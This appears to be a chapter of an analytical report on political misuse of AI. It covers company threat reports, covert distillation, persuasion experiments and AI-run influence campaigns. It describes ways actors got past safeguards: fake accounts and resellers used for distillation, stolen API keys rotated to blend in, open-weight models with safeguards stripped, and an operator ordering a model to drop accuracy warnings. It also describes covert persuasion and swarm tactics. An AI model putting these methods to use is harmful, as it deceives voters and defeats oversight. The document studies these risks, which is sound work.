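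All four companies have an interest in how the public sees these risks. Anthropic gains if readers believe that its safeguards work and that its Chinese competitors cheat. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the November findings alongside a promotion for a Google security product. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese-linked accounts intervening in a debate where OpenAI has money at stake. These interests don't make the findings false. Anthropic also published facts that embarrass it, such as Claude's part in building a surveillance system for Mali, and these are easier to believe for that reason.

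The largest gap is the use of AI on private machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't read the requests or ban the user. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's system, but the ban did not affect the system, which ran on local models, according to The Next Web. OpenAI learned of a campaign against the Chinese government's critics because a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on it. The campaign involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

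Anthropic also came across surveillance work by accident. It accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. It found that one of these requests, for an analysis of camera footage of one person, came from a user it thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. It found others from engineers building a police case system. These people thought they were using Chinese models. If Anthropic is right about who they were, this kind of surveillance work normally happens where American companies can't see it, so their reports understate it by an unknown amount.

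Many actors also use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. Each company may describe its own part of such a campaign without knowing how the parts fit together.

### Why the strongest models are almost absent

Apart from one distillation campaign, all of Anthropic's misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos. One explanation is that safeguards and restricted access work. Mythos models were not open to the general public, and Fable had stronger protection against harmful hacking requests. The best evidence is that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. A Russian-speaking criminal also attacked about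 thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. But a company can only describe attempts it detected, so a record of disrupted attempts doesn't show how many others went ahead.

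The other explanation is that most political actors don't need the best models. They used Claude and ChatGPT to write posts, translate, draft contracts, build software and report to their bosses, and cheaper models do all of this well. Even the hackers used familiar methods. If so, the newest model adds little to political danger for now, and the spread of fairly good models matters more.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 during 2026, so nobody could have misused it at the start of the period. Some actors may also have kept using the model they had already built their tools around.

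The evidence that safeguards keep people from top models is strongest where someone tried to get one and failed, as in the two cases above, but both involved a company or a criminal with a technical goal. I know of no comparable case of a propagandist, and the tasks propagandists set suggest that they had little reason to try. It will be easier to tell the explanations apart once people can download models as strong as Fable, because safeguards will no longer block access. If political actors then switch to those models and their operations become more ambitious, lack of access was holding them back, whereas if little changes, they never needed the strongest models.

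Even safeguards that work can move misuse elsewhere. Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes how a platform sent its users' sensitive requests about altering a virus to a rival model after Claude refused them. The public's protection then depends on the least careful company whose model is good enough.

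### Open weights, copying and stolen access

Open-weight models are the simplest way for a political actor to get capable AI. Downloading one is usually legal and requires no account, and the safeguards are easy to remove.

In distillation, which is less direct, a developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" to imitate the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to developers who do it secretly, through fake accounts, stolen payment cards and resellers that hide where requests come from. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026 and more than 23 million to Moonshot. The developers especially wanted Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before answering, because a student that learns to reason better improves at many tasks.

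Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation, which trains a student model on exchanges copied from a teacher model, can give the student dangerous biological or hacking skills even when those exchanges contain little about either subject. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Google (2026) also found frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models. If a developer releases its student as an open-weight model, a political party or security service can use the copied abilities without doing any copying itself. It is much harder to establish how much of any particular open model's ability came from distillation.

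Actors can also steal access to the original model. AI companies give customers keys, which are long passwords that let software use a model at the customer's expense. The activist who attacked European parties wrote a program to find keys that people had left in public files, then switched between them so that the requests blended in with the owners'. A criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks. A stolen key gives an attacker access to the full model, but the safeguards stay on and the developer can still notice the misuse.

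### How long before a capability spreads

Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, other people can get a similar ability once someone releases an open-weight model that is as good. The longer that takes, the more time the company's safeguards provide.

Suppose, for illustration, that open models take three months to catch up in general ability and six months in hacking. Everyone in Anthropic's cases used models that existed by the end of August 2026, so open models would match those models' general ability by about the end of November and their hacking ability by about the end of February 2027. If both delays were twice as long, the dates would be the end of February and the end of August 2027. Most of the misusers had models weaker than the best available, which open models could match sooner. Under any of these assumptions, much of what Anthropic caught people doing in mid-2026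 would be possible on private computers within about a year.

Restricting access to a model delays the spread of its capabilities. If a company shares a model only with trusted partners for four months before selling it, and open models match it three months after the sale, the capability becomes freely available seven months after the partners got it. Keeping the model private also prevents others from training copies on its outputs. But the delay ends sooner if a rival sells an equally good model, and defenders benefit only if they are among the partners or can prepare in some other way.

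These dates also rest on the assumption that open models match private ones in practice. An open model that does as well on tests may still do worse on long, messy jobs. Running the largest models also takes expensive hardware, which is a greater obstacle for a lone activist than for a government. A ministry that needs a year to connect cameras, phone records and police files has little reason to wait for the best model, because it can build the system around an open one now and switch to a better one later.

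## Testing whether more capable models are more persuasive

Few of the propagandists in the companies' threat reports used the strongest models, which would make sense if stronger models were no better at changing minds. This part of the claim is easier to test than most because researchers can measure persuasion in controlled experiments, while they can't run experiments on coups or wars.

### How researchers measure persuasion

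In a typical experiment, each participant rates their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns participants to a treatment group, which talks to an AI instructed to argue for the statement, or a control group, which talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If the treatment group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the gap comes from the conversation.

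An effect of 8 points may have come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 8 percent of people changed sides. Researchers have to ask the same people again weeks or months later to find out whether the change lasts.

### Scale, tuning and prompting compared

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes the largest study of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in three experiments. They talked with one of 19 models about positions drawn from a set of 707. The models ranged from very small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were then among the most advanced. Conversations averaged nine minutes.

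Scale and post-training usually improve together. Scale is the amount of computing used in a model's initial training on huge quantities of text, and post-training is what developers do afterwards to shape how the model behaves. To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same post-training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 points of persuasion. The increase was 1.59 points across all the models, but only 0.32 among the commercial models, whose post-training varies from company to company. That last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

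Since each tenfold step adds the same amount, the overall result amounts to a formula:

*gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing)*

A hundredfold increase in computing is two tenfold steps, so it would add about 3.2 points, or between about 2.1 and 4.3 given the uncertainty in the slope. The central estimate would raise the leading models from 10.6 points to about 13.8, making them roughly 30 percent more persuasive.

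Differences in post-training could matter as much as scale. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two are the same size. By the formula, an equal gain from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computing power.

The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference. Adding a second AI, called a reward model, worked better. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

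The last column below shows how much extra computing would produce the same gain, according to the formula. It is only a rough guide because the comparisons involve different models and starting points.

| Change | Starting effect | Gain | Equivalent increase in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the training compute | 10.6 | 3.2 | 100-fold |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | about 160-fold |
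| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | about 29-fold |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | about 2.5-fold |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | about 28-fold |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | about 2-fold |

Many people most fear personalisation, which means fitting the argument to what the model knows about a person. The team tried giving models the participant's own explanation of their view, and training them on details such as age and party. No method increased persuasion by more than one point. Prompts that told the model to use moral appeals or to listen sympathetically did worse than a prompt that told it to be as persuasive as it could.

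For an actor with a small open model, tuning for persuasion probably matters more than general capability. In the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 to 9 points, level with the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For an actor with a leading model, tuning added less than a tenfold increase in computing would. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading models' drafts may have been too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference.

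The biggest gain in the table came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, and the experiment gives no evidence that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive. Scale is also only one source of capability, since developers use post-training to make models better at mathematics and programming too. The results therefore show that size is a poor guide to persuasiveness, but they do not show that capability is irrelevant to it.

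Training a reward model also requires data, in this case tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers measured before and after. A government or a large party could afford to collect this data much more easily than a lone activist, though an activist can still prompt a model to use facts at no cost.

### More claims, and more false ones

The methods that raised persuasion also led models to make more factual claims. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. When the prompt asked for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

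The extra claims were less reliable. An AI with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold for frontier models, where GPT-4.5 made more false claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

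Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what an actor could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it was about 26 points. Such a model would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

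The falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than the cause of the success. When the team told one large model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. This evidence suggests that a campaign could spread many falsehoods without anyone deciding to lie. It also suggests that lying deliberately would gain a campaign little, though that might not hold for a position with few facts to support it.

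### Single messages

An earlier experiment had suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write arguments of 150 to 250 words about American policies. They tested the arguments on 25,982 adults in spring 2024. A model of average size shifted readers' views by 5.8 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then the leading models, were not reliably more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a far smaller open model, and no model's arguments were reliably more persuasive than those written by people.

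How much a larger model would add depends heavily on the curve fitted to these results. In the team's planned analysis, each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added about 2.9 points, so a hundredfold increase would add 5.8. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better and implied a gain of only 1.25 points. Both curves fit the tested models reasonably well but give different predictions for models that nobody had yet built. The same caution applies to the estimate of 3.2 points for conversations.

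There is some reason to think the flatter curve is right. The only feature that reliably predicted a model's persuasiveness was whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The leading models already had perfect scores on this, so larger models could not score higher.

Conversation may leave more room for improvement than a single message, since the model has to answer objections and find relevant facts. In the Science study, talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction or for tailored messages, but its studies were smaller, and a difference of about three points is easy to miss in a small sample.

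### Voters and candidates

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in December 2025, reports experiments on real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a ballot measure in Massachusetts.

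| Vote | Chatbot's task | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Win Trump supporters over to Harris | 3.9 |
| United States, 2024 | Win Harris supporters over to Trump | 2.3 |
| Canada, 2025 | Promote one of the party leaders | about 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | Promote one of the candidates | about 10 |
| Massachusetts | Argue about legalising psychedelic drugs | 10 or more |

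The American figures come from Science in Poland, which reports effects roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Smithsonian Magazine gives the average for Canada and Poland. Nearly every American voter already had a view of Trump, and earlier research suggests that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well. This could explain the smaller American effect, but the countries differ in many other ways.

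As in the Science study, citing facts and evidence worked well, and some of the claims were false. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. We can learn more from these experiments about which voters an AI can move than about whether a more capable AI would move them further.

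### What the 2026 experiments add

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. They counted how many people agreed with the model's position afterwards, so their figures aren't comparable with average shifts along a scale. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, models raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study. That study had found no clear difference between an older Claude model and advertisements, so Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to recent gains in general capability.

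Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the improvement itself. The advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots wrote a median of more than 600 words and answered each person directly. The models' persuasiveness also doesn't match their general ability very well. At its release, Grok 4 scored about twice as high on a difficult general-knowledge test as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, yet it was the least persuasive model in both of their experiments. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. How each company trains its models probably explains part of the difference.

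The prompt asking for facts also didn't work on every model. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0, so a campaign can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. When not told how to argue, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, and conversations with more of this showed larger shifts. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link to the size of the shift. These are correlations, and a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to people who already seem to agree.

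*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with human persuaders. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

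The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' own and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups in the study, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of what they heard that was false had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

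This supports the earlier finding that the amount of information matters, though Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-5 are an exception. It also suggests that AI can outdo skilled people because it is fast, as many cheap models are. But models still differed, and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best. Neither 2026 study varied scale while holding post-training constant, as the Science study did, and neither included GPT-6 Astra or the Fable models. Newer models are persuasive, often more so than advertisements and experts, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of that comes from general capability.

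### From paid participants to voters

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, and researchers usually paid them. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. They expect comparisons between methods to carry over to other settings better than the absolute effects do. This gives some reason to apply the comparison between tuning and scale elsewhere, but not to forecast votes from the results.

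A campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat these as separate steps and conclude that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale up than chatbot conversations. If 2 percent of voters had a conversation with an effect of 10.6 points, the average across the electorate would move by 0.21 points. A model trained with a hundred times the computing would raise that to about 0.28 points, but persuading another 2 percent of voters to talk would double it to 0.42. The number of people a real campaign reaches therefore matters at least as much as how persuasive its model is.

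An AI company might avoid the problem by slipping arguments into conversations people are already having. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a test of this on 3,160 people who used a chatbot over eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt at persuasion, in a survey at the end, moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

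The covert chatbot may have done poorly because basic income seldom came up, rather than because its arguments were weak. The researchers had expected people to be easy to persuade on this subject because few of them think about it much. The result is probably the best available warning against assuming that effects measured in surveys will be the same in daily life, although even a small shift could matter in a close vote if it reached many millions of users.

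*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told that it intended to persuade them. In one version, participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions before they began. Other research has found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, so a rule that requires only such a label would probably achieve little. Disclosing the intention to persuade doesn't remove the effect entirely, either. According to Nature Asia (2025), many participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments shifted their views even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them.

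The persuasive effects also fade. About two fifths of GPT-4o's effect in the Science study remained after a month, as did about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote or keep talking to them, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated open conversations add up.

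Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to raise the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no sign that the AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were correlated. So the model that changes opinions most in a test might not be the best at getting supporters to vote.

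Voters hear from more than one side, but the experiments that measured these effects gave each person an AI that argued for one position, with no opposing AI. If two campaigns reached the same voters with equally persuasive models, their effects might largely cancel out, and better models on both sides would change little. One side would still have an advantage if only it had tuned its model, or if it could reach many more people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both campaigns had equal access to models, the companies supplying them could still decide which positions the models will argue for.

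## Tracing influence campaigns from content to effect

Researchers recruited the audience for the persuasion experiments, but a real influence operation has to find its own. To judge whether AI has made such operations more dangerous, an assessor has to follow the content through five steps: someone makes it, someone publishes it, real people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those act on it, perhaps by changing their vote or not voting.

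Different organisations can observe different steps. An AI company can see the content its own model writes. A social media platform can count views, though it has to separate real users from fake accounts. To measure belief, researchers have to survey people who saw the content and similar people who didn't. To measure action, they need records of what those people did. Most of the public evidence on AI campaigns covers only the first three steps.

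Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network publishes 9,000 articles and each reaches 20 different readers, or 180,000 in all. If 1 percent of those readers change their minds and 5 percent of those act, the campaign changes what 90 people do. An AI that wrote ten times as many articles would raise this to 900 only if every new article reached 20 new readers. If the same readers spread their attention over 90,000 articles, the result would still be about 90. One item on a radio programme with 200,000 listeners would reach more people than the original 9,000 articles.

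### The Breakout Scale

The disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo designed *The Breakout Scale* (2020) for investigators who can't measure an operation's effect on opinion. They rarely know what the operators wanted, they usually find an operation after it has started, and many other things affect what people think. But they can follow where a message goes. Nimmo calls the place where operators first post a message the insertion point. A breakout happens when someone outside the operation carries the message to a new community.

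| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
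| Three | It breaks out on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar from a fake Iranian website |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Russia's theft and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

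An operation's grade applies to one moment and can later rise or fall. It also describes potential impact. In 2016 Russian operators secretly organised two opposing protests in Houston, and the invitation to one told people to feel free to bring firearms. Nimmo puts this in Category Six because of the danger, although fewer than a dozen people came to one protest, about 60 came to the other, and nobody was hurt.

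Nimmo also counts hostile attention as a breakout, such as when a newspaper debunks a false story and thereby introduces it to new readers. A high grade may therefore mean that many people heard a claim and learned at the same time that it was false.

Low grades can also be misleading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) points out that the scale works better for operations that try to go viral than for those that don't need wide exposure. A campaign that misleads ten diplomats might achieve everything its sponsor wanted and still be graded Category One.

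### What AI changed in recent campaigns

Anthropic graded eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, and none scored above four. The table lists six of the nine.

| Campaign | What the operators used Claude for | Known audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of exactly 50 tweets | No real people, as far as investigators could tell | One |
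| French commercial network | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement beyond its own accounts | Two |
| Iranian propaganda offices | Plans, manuals, personas and messages in six languages | Sympathetic channels carried some of it | Three |
| UAE-directed operation | Human rights reports, UN testimony, files on politicians | Unconfirmed | Three |
| Central African radio | Scripts, news items and staff contracts | Listeners to a station broadcasting daily | Four |
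| Russian state-media desks | News articles, translations and on-screen captions | The existing audiences of Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not graded |

Some of these grades look too high. Nimmo's Category Three requires breakouts, but Anthropic gave a three to the UAE-directed operation mainly because it ran on several platforms. It also gave a three to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, though it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. By Nimmo's definitions, both would probably be twos. The Central African station got its four partly for daily broadcasts, but the Russian mercenary group Wagner had founded it, so at least some of the "mainstream" coverage came from the operation's own outlet.

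The French network is the clearest example of a campaign that produced a lot of content but got little attention. Its operators had Claude rewrite real news stories with a different slant for each country, sometimes in opposite directions. They invented the journalists, gave each site its own account on X, and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles. Most of the articles still drew little response from real readers before Anthropic stopped the network.

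Editors and contractors for Russian state media, by contrast, used Claude inside newsrooms that were already running, to do work that would normally take a team. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, an operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as fact. Some items still had small audiences. One post that investigators matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, while other material went out on air. Nobody outside the newsrooms knows what share of their output involved AI.

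In most of these cases AI replaced staff. The Iranian offices used it for administration as much as for propaganda, and one had it plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party that had lost power. AI also made it easier to work in many languages, and the Iranian offices planned to use 20. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the research company Graphika, likewise found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. Its subtitle calls the material "AI slop", although researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated too.

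None of this gave operators an audience. Those who reached one mostly relied on someone else's, as did both campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that the Iranian campaign invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The campaign scored four, although the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

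The Russian campaign, which scored five, ran a supposed research centre in Latin America under an invented leader called Mia Clark. It also spread fabricated audio. In one clip, a Ukrainian consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, an employee of the state water company seemed to warn that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied this, which is good evidence that officials thought the story had spread, but we can't tell from it how many people in La Paz believed the story or acted on it.

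NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that campaigns aimed at established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The operators also claimed to have provoked a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they made that claim in reports to superiors they had reason to impress.

The scale's blind spot matters most for the UAE-directed operation, whose intended audience may have been only a few dozen people. Its operator copied the identity of a real human rights organisation, wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, and compiled files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in its summary of trends, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm that the material reached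 its audience. If a false witness did change how diplomats saw the war in Sudan, the harm could be large, and counting views would miss it.

### The sceptical case

To test fears about AI disinformation in the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes (images, audio or video made with AI) that WIRED had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or a skilled photo editor, and found that it was modest. They concluded that most of the deception had not required AI.

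This is a good test of uplift, but it has two weaknesses. The collection includes only cases that someone noticed, so the best fakes may be missing. A cost that is modest for one fake also adds up over a thousand, so the argument is stronger for a single video than for a network like the French one. The fabricated audio in Bolivia fits the argument well, since a voice actor could presumably have played an unknown employee of a water company.

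Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, give a more general reason for doubt. They argue that the effect of false content is limited by demand and distribution rather than by the difficulty of making it, because the internet already held far more of it than anyone could read. A fairly small group of people consume most of it, often because it agrees with what they already think, while everyone else mainly follows familiar sources. If people's demand for false content and the time they have for it stay the same, new false content mostly competes with the old. The Bangladesh operator's videos fit this argument, since they were meant for people who already supported the Awami League.

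Several campaigns appear to have had limited reach. OpenAI (2025) revisited Stop News, a probably Russian operation that used AI newsreaders. Its main African account on X had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. Its most popular TikTok video reached 63,300 views. Its YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, and the investigators saw no sign that they had spread further. The supposed institute in Israel that Russian users promoted using ChatGPT scored at the low end of three on the Breakout Scale, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes its reach as modest. OpenAI also found no meaningful breakout for the Chinese-linked posts against American data centres, even though they exploited real worries about energy prices.

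### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Moldova elected a new parliament in September 2025 under heavy pressure from Russia. Shortly before the vote, Recorded Future described several operations attacking President Maia Sandu and her party in *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025), and judged them unlikely to have substantially shaped opinion. The former Sputnik editor who used Claude was part of the same effort. Sandu's party kept its majority, which is consistent with the sceptical view, though the party might have won by more without the campaign.

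The evidence from Armenia suggests the opposite, at least on reach. In July 2026 DFRLab's *Technology & Innovation* page reported that the Russian operation Storm-1516 had shown fabricated stories about the country to millions of social media users. That is a large audience for a small country, if the users were Armenian. But a view may last only a second, and this evidence takes us only as far as the third step.

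In the American midterm elections of November 2026, parties and their allies used AI openly and on a large scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026). The multiple is so high because spending in 2024 was low, at most about $62,000 by implication. About 90 percent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often imitated in deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas.

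The midterm results don't establish the claim in the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, because an election result can't isolate the effect of advertisements. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and voters had many other reasons for their choice. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show AI-made advertisements in some randomly chosen areas, ordinary ones in others and none in the rest. These advertisements are still a better test than the covert networks in one respect, because the campaigns paid for distribution and so got their content in front of voters. The midterms do show that heavy spending on AI content wasn't enough to overcome everything else going against Republicans.

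### Replies to the sceptics

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared articles that a website with ties to Russia published before and after it started using generative AI. With AI, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment its articles remained as persuasive as before. The extra volume would have gained the operators little if the articles had become less persuasive. The study is stronger evidence than a laboratory test with invented propaganda, because the operators were real and chose for themselves how to use the tools.

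The experiment still doesn't answer the sceptics' main point. The researchers gave the articles to the people they surveyed, so the results can't show how many readers the extra articles found. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, similarly accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats the campaigns' influence on public opinion as an open question.

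Another reply is that AI will soon take over distribution too. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) cites American officials and security researchers who had seen Iran, China and groups in Israel use AI agents at every stage of a campaign. The operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards turned off, and set hundreds of agents to work. The agents opened fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. However, the officials were anonymous and the campaigns were crude.

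Some researchers fear a more refined version, which they call an AI swarm. Each fake persona would have its own memory and a consistent character, and would spend weeks talking about ordinary things in an online community before it mentioned politics. A coordinating program would test different messages on different members and pass the ones that drew a friendly response on to the other personas. Members would then see what looked like many independent people reaching the same opinion. People often judge what is reasonable by what those around them seem to think, so the personas might change minds without an especially good argument.

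This would answer Simon and Altay, because a swarm reaches people where they already are, so it doesn't depend on them visiting a fake news site. Parts of such a swarm exist. Anthropic caught a Turkish company selling an election platform for Malaysia. The company ran about a thousand fake accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before it put them to use. Another group, linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK, had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as investigators know, those contacts didn't realise AI was involved.

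Neither operation scored above two. The Malaysian platform's own dashboard showed millions of views for one official, but its operators could also order artificial views, including a million for the prime minister. Nobody has shown that a swarm can win over a community of real people, though success would also be hard to detect. Anthropic noticed the French network when its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, and personas that wrote differently and posted at different times would not leave that pattern. The lack of known successes is therefore weaker evidence of failure for swarms than for fake news sites.

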